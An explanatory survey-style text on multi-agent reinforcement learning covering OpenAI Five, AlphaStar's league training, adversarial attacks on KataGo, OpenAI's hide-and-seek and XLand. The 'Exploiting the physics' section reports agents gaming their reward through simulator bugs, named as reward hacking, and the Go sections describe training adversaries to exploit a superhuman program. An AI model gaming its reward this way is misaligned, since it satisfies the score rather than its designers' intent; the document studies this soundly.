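OpenAI set Dota's rewards by hand, whereas DeepMind had let them evolve in Capture the Flag. Team members who knew the game chose which events to reward and by how much at the start, and changed little afterwards. Winning gave each hero 5 points, and dying subtracted 1. Gold gave 0.006 points per unit, so a hero that collected 1,000 gold early in a game earned 6 points, more than for winning it. OpenAI then subtracted the opposing team's average reward, which made the game zero-sum. It also scaled down every reward except the one for the result as a game went on, because heroes earn far more towards the end.

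They also had to decide how far teammates should share. If a hero earns $\rho_i$ and the average for its team is $\bar{\rho}$, its final reward is

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar{\rho}$$

where $\tau$ is a setting they called team spirit. Suppose one hero earns 10 points and its four teammates earn none. At $\tau = 0.3$ it keeps 7.6 and the others get 0.6 each, and at $\tau = 1$ all five get 2. Low values worked best early in training, when a hero had to find out which of its own actions were useful, and the team gradually raised the setting to 1. The agents' cooperation was therefore partly the designers' work, since the final setting left no hero any reward of its own to protect.

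Berner and colleagues thought the extra rewards were important for success. In a smaller experiment, they rewarded only winning and losing, and to their surprise the agent still learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, though it needed far more experience than an agent with the full reward. This result gives some support to the hope that winning alone could be a sufficient signal, but the same test in Capture the Flag produced no learning. OpenAI Five is weaker evidence about whether competition produces a drive for resources, because it was rewarded directly for gold.

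The hand-built reward could also fail to reflect the network's chance of winning. While looking into a failed surgery, a team member found that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero made it win about 55 per cent of games against the unaltered version. The team believed that training had probably missed this improvement because the total reward was about the same with or without the change.

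The team also found gaps in the self-play curriculum. Roshan is a powerful creature that waits in a fixed place for heroes to attack it. Early in training the agents always lost to Roshan, so they learned to avoid it, and by the time they were strong enough to win they no longer tried. The designers therefore gave Roshan a random amount of health in each game, so that even weak agents could sometimes kill it and learn that it was worth attacking. The change was necessary because playing against opponents would not have taught the agents to fight Roshan.

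### The match record

OpenAI Five lost to several strong teams before it beat the best.

| Date | Opponent | Games won–lost by OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 |
| August 2018, The International | Pain Gaming | 0–1 |
| August 2018, The International | Chinese Legends | 0–1 |
| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 |
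| April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2–0 |

OpenAI attributed the improvement after The International, Dota's annual championship, to eight times as much training compute. The agent had some help in these matches. Both teams had to choose from the same 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and some items were off limits. The agent relied on hand-written rules to buy items, choose which abilities a hero improved, and control the courier that delivers items. It received all the visible information at every step, while a human has to click around the map to find it. It reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, slightly faster than a typical person's 250.

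Two games against one team are little evidence of how the agent would cope with unusual play, so OpenAI opened it to the public for four days. It won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. Berner and colleagues counted a game as a win if the humans abandoned it, which accounts for 3,140 of the 7,215 wins. Some players quit as soon as both sides had chosen their heroes. Without the abandoned games, the agent won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0 per cent. It lost its 42 games to 29 teams, so at least one team beat it more than once. But there were too few losses to suggest that, within the four days, players found a trick everyone could copy.

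### How far the skills carried

In 2018 OpenAI called its Dota system a step towards AI that could handle the complexity and uncertainty of the real world. The size of that step depends on how well the agents could perform outside their training conditions, and Capture the Flag provides better evidence on this. The FTW agents played well on new maps, in teams of other sizes and with human partners. Jaderberg and colleagues also tested them on a game called fetch, in which two agents collect flags with no opponents. Without any training on fetch, they averaged 37 flags per match, compared with 44 for similar agents trained only on that game. Self-play agents with Quake's standard points averaged 9. But fetch is otherwise the same as Capture the Flag, so this result shows transfer only to a very similar task.

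The design of the network also affected scores in the fetch test. The FTW agent combines a fast network, which updates at every step, with a slower one that updates every 5 to 20 steps and helps it plan and use its memory. Without the slower network, the score fell from 37 to 23. Capture the Flag is therefore weaker evidence than Dota that standard algorithms and enough computing power suffice.

OpenAI Five had trained only with copies of itself, but it could also play alongside humans, and testers said they felt supported by it. OpenAI had expected playing with humans to need separate training. The result is surprising because Lanctot and colleagues had found that laser-tag agents did much worse with unfamiliar partners, though OpenAI did not publish a comparable measurement.

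Adding new heroes was harder. After The International, OpenAI spent several weeks training the agent with up to 25 heroes. The agent reached about the level of the top 5 per cent of human players with the new heroes but did not become good enough in time for the match against OG. In a later small experiment, Berner and colleagues trained with 80 heroes and found that early learning was only about 20 per cent slower. They warned that the gap might grow later in training, when the 25-hero attempt had run into difficulty.

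Neither group reported trying its trained agent on an unrelated game, but both expected their training methods to apply more widely. Jaderberg and colleagues thought theirs should work in many multi-agent systems because it assumes little about the structure of the game. Berner and colleagues suggested that theirs could solve any continuous zero-sum game between two teams, provided that hundreds of thousands of copies of the game could run in parallel. Both claims are about training a new specialist for each game, whereas the autocurriculum route to general AI depends on the stronger claim that a single agent's skills grow more general as its world becomes richer. Even Dota 2's complicated world did not settle whether they do, since an agent with 45,000 years of experience in the game still had to learn each new hero.

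### What became of the methods

According to Smithsonian Magazine, DeepMind moved its agents from the simplified research version of Quake III Arena to the full game. In one of the two versions, some agents found a bug that gave a teammate a burst of speed when they shot that teammate in the back. DeepMind developed the idea of a varied population further in AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, and later tested agents in its XLand project on capture the flag without training them on it.

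OpenAI retired OpenAI Five from competition two days after it beat OG, but said it would keep using Dota to research learning from less data and cooperating with people. By then, OpenAI had also used Five's training system, Rapid, to train a policy to turn a block in the fingers of a robot hand. The policy was trained entirely in simulation and worked on the physical hand. OpenAI's later project to solve a Rubik's Cube with a robot hand replaced surgery with training new networks to imitate old ones, which let the designers remove parts of a network as well as add them.

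## AlphaStar and league training

In StarCraft II, two players each start with a small base and a few workers. They gather resources, build armies and try to destroy all of each other's buildings. Each player chooses one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and call for different strategies. Players see enemy units only when their own are near enough. DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the highest league of human players, in 2019. Unlike the training of the Capture the Flag and Dota 2 agents, AlphaStar's training started from recordings of human games and included some agents trained only to find weaknesses in others.

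### Why self-play was not enough

StarCraft's units counter one another much as in rock-paper-scissors, so an agent that plays only its latest copy can switch from one army to the next and end up back where it began. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), even fictitious self-play against a mixture of past strategies did not produce strong players. Some strategies are also easier to improve than others. As the agent gets better at an easy one, the rest look worse by comparison, and it abandons them before learning to play them well.

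New strategies are hard to find. An agent has up to $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step and takes thousands of them before it learns whether it has won. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. To benefit from aircraft, it must follow a precise series of instructions to build them and then learn to use them, and every clumsy attempt does worse than using ground units. Exploration by exploitation fails here because no small change to the policy earns more reward.

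### Starting from human games

The team therefore began with imitation, training a network for each race to predict players' actions in 971,000 recorded games by people in the top 22 per cent. The network also received a summary of the player's strategy, called $z$, which listed the first 20 units and buildings and everything else that appeared during the game. After further training on 16,000 games won by very strong players, the imitating agents ranked above 84 per cent of human players.

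DeepMind then trained the agents with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. To keep their play close to human play, it penalised each agent when its action probabilities differed from those of the imitation network. It also sometimes gave the agents it meant to enter against people a $z$ from a random human game, with extra reward for following it, for example by building the same things in nearly the same order. These agents therefore kept practising strategies that they might otherwise have dropped.

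Vinyals and colleagues measured what each use of human data added, in a smaller experiment with one race and one map. On their rating scale, a program that never acts scores 0, the game's built-in "very easy" opponent scores 418, and its "elite" opponent scores 603.

| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning, starting from imitation | 1,020 |
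| The same, with the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with the strategy summaries | 1,540 |

Trained without human games, the agent ended up weaker than the "very easy" opponent. When it started from imitation, competition raised its rating by only 84 points until the designers also kept its play close to what people do. This is a difficulty for the claim that competition generates the problems an agent needs. DeepMind wrote that even a full league would have had "almost no chance" without prior knowledge, but this experiment had no exploiters and was too short to test that. OpenAI Five managed without human games, but its designers also supplied knowledge that winning and losing did not, by setting rewards for gold, kills and much else.

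### Three kinds of agent

People who want to improve at StarCraft often practise against a friend who repeats one awkward strategy until they learn to counter it. This helps even if the friend would lose to everyone else. League training applies this idea to a growing pool of opponents. The training program periodically saves a frozen copy of an agent, which stays in the pool but no longer learns. It may also reset the agent itself to the imitation network.

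| Role | Opponents | When a frozen copy joins | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents; 50% all past players; 15% past main exploiters and old main agents it can no longer beat | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, or their older copies if it wins too rarely to learn | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time |
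| League exploiter | All past players | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% chance each time |

A main exploiter is trained to find a flaw in the current main agents. Once a frozen copy of it has joined the league, the main agents keep playing against it until they can beat it. A league exploiter is trained to find a strategy that no agent in the league can beat. Neither exploiter has to be a good all-round player. Resetting them makes them more likely to find a different flaw next time.

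Resetting the exploiters is practical only because the imitation network already plays well, so the human games supported the league throughout training as well as providing its starting point. *TStarBot-X* (2020), an attempt to build such a league with less computing power, points out that AlphaStar's exploiters could catch up, within one training period, with a main agent that had never been reset. On the smaller project, the same number of steps took more than ten days.

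### Practising against the hardest opponents

To avoid wasting games on weak old players, AlphaStar used prioritised fictitious self-play, which chooses opponent $B$ with probability

$$P(B)=\frac{f(p_B)}{\sum_C f(p_C)}, \qquad f(p)=(1-p)^k$$

where $p_B$ is the agent's chance of beating $B$, the sum runs over all the candidates, and a larger $k$ concentrates play on the hardest ones. Take $k=2$ and three opponents that the agent beats with probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81, so the agent meets them in about 1, 23 and 76 per cent of its games.

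The rule also keeps a new challenger from making up too few of the games when the history is long, a problem that new champions had in the Core War experiment. Suppose an agent beats 99 old players nine times in ten and a new exploiter only once in ten. Equal sampling would give the exploiter 1 per cent of the games. With $k=2$, the exploiter gets $0.81/(99\times0.01+0.81)$, or 45 per cent.

Main exploiters and struggling main agents would learn little from opponents far above their level, so the designers instead used $f(p)=p(1-p)$ for them, which favours opponents of similar strength. The same three opponents would then get about 21, 58 and 21 per cent of the games.

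Vinyals and colleagues compared these components in further small experiments. Plain self-play reached a rating of 1,519, slightly below the 1,540 of an equal mixture of self-play and prioritised sampling. But its average win rate against its most difficult past version was 46 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the mixture. Agents trained by sampling equally from past versions forgot little but reached only 1,143. Exploiters closed particular gaps and also made the main agents stronger in general. Adding main exploiters to the mixture raised the main agents' rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824.

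### AlphaStar against people

The full league had three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters. Each agent trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's specialised AI chips, with 16,000 matches running at once, and the league's training produced almost 900 frozen players. DeepMind then entered the main agents anonymously on Battle.net, the game's public ladder, against people who had agreed to take part. In the final evaluation, AlphaStar won 25 of 30 games as Protoss and 18 of 30 each as Terran and Zerg. Its ratings placed it above 99.8 per cent of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server.

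An earlier version had beaten the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 10–0 in December 2018, but people disputed how much of that victory came from speed and a better view of the map. That version did not have to move a camera and could act more often than the later one. It played only one race on one map, and Wünsch was not playing his usual race. A prototype that used a camera lost another game to Komincz.

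For the ladder, DeepMind restricted AlphaStar to a camera view and 22 actions in five seconds. As Protoss, it averaged 187 effective actions a minute against 165 for humans, but its peak was 587 against their 1,814. It could still select units anywhere and, outside the camera's view, aim more precisely than a person. Wünsch judged the conditions fair, though he had joined the team and co-written the paper. In the small experiments, halving the action limit lowered the rating by only 4 points and removing it lowered the rating by 148, possibly because agents then refined their handling of units instead of learning strategies. Speed alone therefore doesn't explain AlphaStar's strength, but these figures don't measure how much its precision helped.

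Results within the league suggested that the main agents were becoming more robust. Main exploiters became less successful over time, and the main agents did steadily better against 17 strategies kept out of training. But Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the ladder games did not directly measure whether someone who played AlphaStar repeatedly could find a way to beat it. Komincz said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

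### An exploiter for a superhuman Go program

Researchers could run that test on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play in the manner of AlphaZero, without a league. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained what was in effect a main exploiter against it:

1. A new, untrained network plays only against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves.
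2. When it searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. It starts against an early, weak version of KataGo and moves on to stronger ones as it wins. Later opponents also search further ahead.

The first such adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule and trained a second adversary, which gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

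The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. With ten million positions per move, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the adversary took 14 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

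The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs easily beat the adversary. Other researchers had argued that such cycles fade from games like Go as players get better, but Wang and colleagues found one that includes a program much stronger than human champions. Self-play had not removed KataGo's weakness, presumably because it did little to reward a copy of KataGo for playing so badly in this particular way.

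### Attempts at a defence

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which the adversary's trick was already under way. By May 2023 the original adversary had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

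In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested a December 2023 version of KataGo. One new adversary won 91 per cent of games against it when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. This adversary used a trick unrelated to the earlier attack, making KataGo give away two stones for nothing. The researchers also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. An adversary still won 78 per cent of games by capturing rings, which led them to suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness.

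Their other defence was an arms race. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo partly against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. The final KataGo beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds. A new adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train that KataGo, won 81 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096. The final adversary from the arms race did better against deep search, winning 42 per cent of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

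Competition kept producing problems in this experiment, but every adversary in the arms race used some variation on the ring attack. A person would see these as one problem, while KataGo had to learn each variation almost separately. An endless supply of challenges is much less useful as a route to general AI if the agent draws no general lesson from them.

The arms race resembles a small league with one main agent and one exploiter, but Tseng and colleagues trained each adversary from the previous one and never reset it. AlphaStar's designers reset their main exploiters every time so that they would look for different weaknesses. Resetting the adversaries in Go would take a lot of computing power, since finding attacks already took 18 times as much as defending against them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that needs less computing power. It trains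 no opponent and searches instead for situations that a policy handles badly.

### Whether leagues are harder to exploit

Both groups of Go researchers suggested that training with a population of strategies, as AlphaStar did, might be more robust than self-play. Results from smaller problems give this some support. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) found in two simple environments that attackers needed more training to beat an agent that had faced varied opponents, and that larger populations gave more protection. *Learning to Contest* (2026) compares two ways to protect a cooperating group from a free-rider. Groups trained against a growing pool of exploiters had exploitability scores of 1.20 to 1.51, compared with 1.90 to 2.24 for groups trained against one unchanging adversary and 6 for an unprotected group.

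Small projects can now train agents in leagues too. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports training a racing agent against its own past versions and 20 fixed opponents in about 27 hours on a single graphics card.

Longer training does not by itself make self-play agents robust. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary attacks self-play agents in small poker games and other environments by removing some of their available actions at critical moments. The agents did not recover with more training, and in one family of poker games the adversary's advantage over removing actions at random grew with the size of the game.

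*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests leagues more directly, in a fighting game. Almost all the tested agents trained with two-player methods, including league training and Policy Space Response Oracles, were harder to exploit than an agent trained in the single-player game. But a newly trained exploiter eventually beat each of them more than half the time, so none was close to a Nash equilibrium. Human players also beat them fairly consistently by playing defensively and timing their low kicks well.

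## Hide-and-seek and the emergence of tool use

StarCraft's rules fix what each unit can do, but agents in a simulated physical world might find uses that nobody assigned to objects. In 2019, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI built a hide-and-seek game in which the reward depended only on who could see whom. The hiders still learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in.

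### Competing with simulated bodies

Competition in simulated physics goes back at least to 1994, when Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures that fought over a cube. A creature's genes specified its body, made of jointed blocks, as well as the circuits that moved it. Two creatures started on opposite sides of the cube and had eight seconds to get control of it. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are their final distances from the cube, the first creature's score was

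$$f_1 = 1 + \frac{d_2 - d_1}{d_1 + d_2}$$

so a creature gained by getting close and also by keeping its rival away. The best fifth of each generation survived and produced the next one. Some creatures evolved arms that covered the cube, and others shoved their opponent aside. In some runs two species overtook each other many times, but in another, one species succeeded early and the other never found an answer. Sims warned that evolving creatures would inevitably find and exploit any bug in the physics that gave them free energy.

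Bansal and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of evolution and gave their agents fixed bodies. In their version of sumo, two humanoids or two four-legged "ants" try to knock each other down or out of a ring. The winner gets 1,000 points, the loser gets −1,000, and both get −1,000 for a draw. Humanoids learned to hold a stable stance and head-butt. In one run, an agent at the edge of the ring stepped out of the way of a charging opponent. The researchers had not rewarded any of these moves. When they kept the early reward for standing in place throughout training, the sumo agents learned only to stand and move towards the centre.

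Bansal and colleagues concluded that competing agents can behave in far more complex ways than one would expect from their environment. They also tested whether sumo training helped without an opponent, by pushing a trained agent with simulated wind. At the weakest force, it stayed up for an average of 372 steps out of a possible 500, compared with 179 for an agent that had learned to walk alone. At three times that force, the averages were 123 and 95. Some of the balance carried over, although the comparison slightly favors the sumo agent because the walking agent had never had to withstand a shove.

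### The rules of hide-and-seek

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers among randomly placed walls and rooms. Agents can drag boxes and ramps and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An episode lasts 240 time steps. During the first 96 steps (40 per cent), the seekers cannot move and no agent receives any reward, which gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange the objects.

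At each later step, the hiders get +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. Agents also lose points for straying too far from the play area, but they earn nothing for touching, moving or locking an object.

The researchers trained the agents with the same system and standard algorithm as OpenAI Five. Each agent has its own memory and acts on its own observations. It receives the positions of objects and players as numbers, but only for those in front of it and in its line of sight. But during training, the part of the system that estimates future reward can also use information the agent cannot see, according to *emergent tool use*, OpenAI's post accompanying the paper.

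### Six stages

The agents went through six stages. The episode counts are approximate totals from the start of training.

| Stage | New strategy | Episodes so far |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders flee and seekers pursue them | From the start |
| Shelters | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them | 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers move a ramp to the shelter and climb in | 100 million |
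| Ramp defence | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there | 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers ride to the shelter on top of a box | 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build | Later still |

Each new strategy changed which behaviors earned reward for the other team. Once the seekers could chase well, running away stopped working and the hiders benefited from building shelters. Those shelters made ramps useful to the seekers for the first time. The hiders could probably learn to build shelters in small steps, since even a single box that briefly blocks the seekers' view earns some reward. A ramp doesn't help a seeker until it is against the right wall and the seeker has climbed it, which may help explain why ramp use took another 75 million episodes.

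Box surfing is possible because agents move by applying a force to themselves, and the simulation allows this even when they are not on the ground. If an agent stands on a box and grabs it, the box moves with the agent. The seekers learned to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp onto the box and ride it to the shelter.

Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage. The next stage took another 270 million episodes to appear, so anyone who had stopped training at 300 million would have concluded that the game had four stages. The strategies also accumulated to some extent, which is not guaranteed in an autocurriculum. Hiders in the final stage still built shelters but added a precaution. These results are strong evidence that competition can produce new problems, and new ways of solving them, without directly rewarding those behaviours.

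The agents had to discover how to use the objects and actions available to them, but the designers still contributed more than the reward. They chose objects that could form walls and objects that could get an agent over them, gave the agents a command for locking objects in place, and held the seekers still while the hiders built.

### How much experience and variety it took

With the default settings, the agents needed 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion time steps, to reach ramp defence, which took 34 hours. The network was small, with 1.6 million parameters, about a hundredth of the number in OpenAI Five, but it needed a lot of training. Baker and colleagues suggest that this is because the reward is only indirectly related to the behaviour it eventually produces.

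Batch size, the amount of experience used in each policy update, also mattered. Agents trained with batches of 8,000 or 16,000 never reached ramp defence in the number of episodes they had. From 32,000 upwards, larger batches greatly shortened training time but had little effect on the number of episodes needed. The result fits the claim that standard algorithms suffice given enough computing power. It also shows that a smaller laboratory could easily have run the same experiment and seen only the first few stages.

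In the full game, the team sizes, number of boxes, walls and starting positions changed between episodes. When the researchers removed some of this variation, agents in some of the simpler versions did not get through all six stages. Bansal and colleagues had run into a related problem with penalty kicks. A kicker trained with the ball always in the same place learned a kick that worked only from there, and one trained with full variation from the start did not learn to kick. They solved this by increasing the variation gradually.

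A program can also learn to choose the layouts. *AutoDIME* (2022) describes a "teacher" that picks starting conditions for a simpler version of hide-and-seek with two players on each side. One teacher was rewarded for finding layouts where estimates of the agents' future reward disagreed, a sign that the agents still had something to learn there. Agents trained with this teacher went through all four stages of the simpler game, up to ramp defence, although the published curve comes from a single training run. The teacher could rearrange the existing boxes and ramp but could not add new kinds of object.

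### Competition compared with curiosity

Designers can instead reward agents for novelty, which researchers call intrinsic motivation. The simplest form counts how often an agent has been in each state and rewards it more for reaching states it has rarely visited. Baker and colleagues tried this in the hide-and-seek world, along with random network distillation, which uses a neural network's prediction errors to recognise unfamiliar observations.

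The agents' behavior depended on what counted as a state. When the count covered only the positions of the boxes on the floor, a single agent could reach new states only by moving boxes, and it did so. When the researchers added more information, such as the boxes' rotation and speed, agents found new states more easily and interacted with the objects less. When the count included everything that hide-and-seek agents observe, they did little of interest with the boxes. OpenAI described the agents rewarded for novelty as moving objects "in a seemingly undirected fashion", whereas agents trained by competition built shelters.

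OpenAI took this as a reason to expect competition to scale better as worlds grow larger. This is plausible, because a larger world contains more trivial novelties, and most of them don't help an agent beat an opponent. But the comparison partly depends on which behaviour people recognise. Curiosity gave the agents no reason to hide, so they had little reason to build shelters. The designers' choice of game directed the competing agents much as their choice of state representation directed the curious ones. The experiment therefore shows that hide-and-seek led to more purposeful use of these objects than the curiosity rewards the team tried, but not whether the same would hold for other games or against better forms of curiosity.

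### Five transfer tests

If the agents had learned general skills, those skills should have helped them with other tasks. To test this, Baker and colleagues built five tasks in the same simulated world and trained three kinds of agent on them. One had already played hide-and-seek, another had been trained to explore with a count-based reward, and the third started from scratch.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Effect of hide-and-seek training |
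|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch boxes move out of sight and predict how many went to one side | No gain |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the starting point | Slight gain |
| Sequential lock | Lock several boxes in an order that it has to discover, using ramps to move between rooms | Slight gain |
| Construction from a blueprint | Put boxes on marked spots | Slight gain |
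| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | No gain |

The last result is the most informative because the hide-and-seek agents had built shelters in millions of episodes, yet this gave them no advantage when they had to protect a cylinder. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents could clearly move objects precisely but could not use this skill in other contexts after a small amount of further training.

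Baker and colleagues attribute the mixed results to entangled skills. A person who can build a wall for one purpose can build one for another, but the network had learned to move boxes as part of a pattern of behaviour that also involved teammates, seekers and the preparation phase. Further training could not easily separate that skill from the rest. They conjecture that the three gains came from reusing what the network had learned about representing objects, whereas gains on the other two would have required reusing the skills themselves.

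The test results count against the claim that agents in a rich world acquire general skills. OpenAI hoped that agents would represent their skills in a more reusable way if they had to use them in more contexts. Too few contexts is a reasonable guess about why the tests went badly, but the hide-and-seek experiment did not test this explanation.

*AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report by the MirroS laboratory, examines transfer in the other direction, from general knowledge to hide-and-seek. A pretrained model plays a version with one hider and one seeker, in which the hider arranges the scene first. The model sees only generated first-person images and acts by writing short Python programs. After each round of five games, each side reviews what went wrong and adds written notes to a "playbook" for the next round. The hiders were building shelters by round 4 (at most 20 games), and the seekers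 were using a ramp to cross walls by round 10 (at most 50 games).

The report's abstract describes this as a substantial gain in learning efficiency over the original study, which took millions of episodes. Its detailed account warns against comparing the numbers directly, because the model already knew about objects, tools and geometry from its training data and only had to apply that knowledge. OpenAI's agents started with random networks. If anything, the experiment suggests that competition was an inefficient way to acquire ideas that other training could supply.

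### Exploiting the physics

The agents also found flaws in the simulation, as Sims had predicted evolving creatures would. Packt relays several examples from OpenAI's post:

- Before the designers added a penalty for leaving the play area, hiders in rare cases took a box and ran away with it endlessly.
- Hiders abused the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area altogether.
- Seekers learned that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle would launch them upwards.

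This kind of behaviour is now called reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Language models do it too. The agents had no way to distinguish using a ramp cleverly from exploiting a fault in the software, since both earned the same reward.

Baker and colleagues also count box surfing, one of the six stages, among the exploits. It results from a loose rule about when agents may push themselves along. A real person standing on a box cannot drag it across the floor by pulling on it. Surf defence exists only as a response to box surfing, so two of the six stages depend on this quirk. Both stages still show agents adapting to each other, and they are good evidence that competing agents will search an environment more thoroughly than its designers have. But they are weaker evidence that a physically realistic world leads agents to skills people would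 find useful.

The agents' ability to find loopholes also makes environments harder to build. Exploiting any flaw the designers leave in may become the best strategy, and the designers may not find out for hundreds of millions of episodes. Baker and colleagues named designing environments without such unwanted behaviour as an important direction for research.

### Where the curriculum ran out

Bansal and colleagues had argued that agents' behaviour can be far more complex than their environment. Baker and colleagues described the strategies available in hide-and-seek as "inherently bounded" and thought that agents would probably not get beyond the six stages without changes to the game. These views are compatible, because competition can lead agents to any strategy an environment allows, but the environment limits how many useful strategies there are. Go has simple rules and a vast number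 of useful strategies, whereas a player with a few boxes and two ramps has a limited number of ways to hide.

*Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes autocurricula that keep choosing tasks at the edge of an agent's ability. They end when no such task remains, and can continue forever only if the space of tasks contains unlimited complexity. *SPADE* (2026) reports an argument that systems level off once they have exhausted the ways their environment can vary. In hide-and-seek, random walls and team sizes produced an enormous number of layouts, but a new layout may not pose a new problem for an agent that already knows how to lock every movable object it sees.

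Giving the agents more actions or an unlimited score would not be enough either. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) argues that neither makes an environment open-ended, and that an agent can keep improving only if it can keep acquiring useful information about its environment. *Autoverse* (2024), published five years after the hide-and-seek work, observed that nobody had yet seen literally open-ended learning in virtual environments built for that purpose.

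Baker and colleagues released the code for their environment so that others could extend it. Hide-and-seek had reduced the work of inventing problems within a world, but a seventh stage would probably have required people to expand the world by designing new objects or rules.

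## XLand and training across a vast space of tasks

In 2021 DeepMind announced XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world. A program does much of the work of expanding it by assembling the terrain, the objects and the rules for scoring. DeepMind's announcement, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), notes that AlphaZero had to train separately on each game. The XLand team wanted a single agent that could play games it had never seen.

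### What makes up a task

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, write a task as

$$x = \big(w,\ (g_1,\dots,g_n),\ (\pi_2,\dots,\pi_n)\big)$$

where $w$ is a world, $g_i$ is the goal of player $i$, and $\pi_2,\dots,\pi_n$ are the policies of the co-players. Player 1 is the agent itself.

The world is the terrain, objects and player positions at the start of an episode. The terrain is made of tiles at different heights, the objects are movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs, and there are up to three players. Each player carries one of two gadgets. One freezes an object in place for five seconds. The other removes an object or a player for three seconds and then returns it to its starting position. A grid of 9 by 9 tiles allows more than $10^{16}$ different terrains.

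The definition of a task includes the co-players because they can change what the agent should do. For example, the agent's goal might be to hold either a purple or a yellow sphere. If another player runs off with the purple sphere, the agent should go for the yellow one. If the other player tags the agent on sight, the agent should first hide or tag that player.

An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes at normal speed, and the agent earns 1 point for every step at which its goal is satisfied. Its policy receives a small first-person image and a description of its own goal, but not the other players' goals or its own reward, so the agent has to judge from the image whether it has succeeded.

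### Goals as logical statements

Goals are built from predicates, which are statements about the present state of the world that are either true or false. XLand has four relations (near, on, see and hold), which combine with the players, objects and floors to give 212 predicates. Predicates joined by "and" form an option, and options joined by "or" form a goal. If $\phi_{ij}(s)$ is 1 when predicate $j$ of option $i$ is true in state $s$, and 0 otherwise, the reward is

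$$r_g(s) = \max_i \min_j \phi_{ij}(s)$$

The minimum is 1 only if every predicate in an option is true, and the maximum is 1 if at least one option is satisfied. Hide-and-seek needs just one predicate per player:

$$g_{\text{seek}} = \text{see}(\text{me}, \text{opponent}), \qquad g_{\text{hide}} = \text{not}(\text{see}(\text{opponent}, \text{me}))$$

Here "me" refers to the player who has the goal. Exactly one of the two goals is satisfied at any moment, so the game is fully competitive.

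Most games fall between rivalry and cooperation. To measure how competitive a game is, Stooke and colleagues list every combination of true and false predicates, keep those that reward at least one player, and calculate the share that does not reward everyone. Suppose one player wants to hold a yellow sphere and the other wants to be near a yellow pyramid. Of the four combinations, one rewards nobody, one rewards both players and two reward only one of them, so the game's competitiveness is 2/3. A game in which both players have the same goal has a competitiveness of 0.

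Goals drawn at random almost never produce a fully competitive game, so the designers wrote a search program that repeatedly edits the goals until a game is about as competitive as they want. This let them control the distribution of competitiveness across the available games, but not which of those games an agent would train on.

With three options of three predicates each, there are more than $10^{37}$ two-player games. The games are less varied than this count suggests, because swapping a purple sphere for a yellow one counts as a new game.

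### Why a plain average would mislead

Some XLand tasks offer hundreds of points and others only a few. Suppose the best possible scores on three tasks are 800, 20 and 20. An agent that scores 800, 0 and 0 averages 267, while an agent that scores 600, 20 and 20 averages only 213, although it does well on all three. Dividing each score by the best possible one corrects this, and the averages become 0.33 and 0.92.

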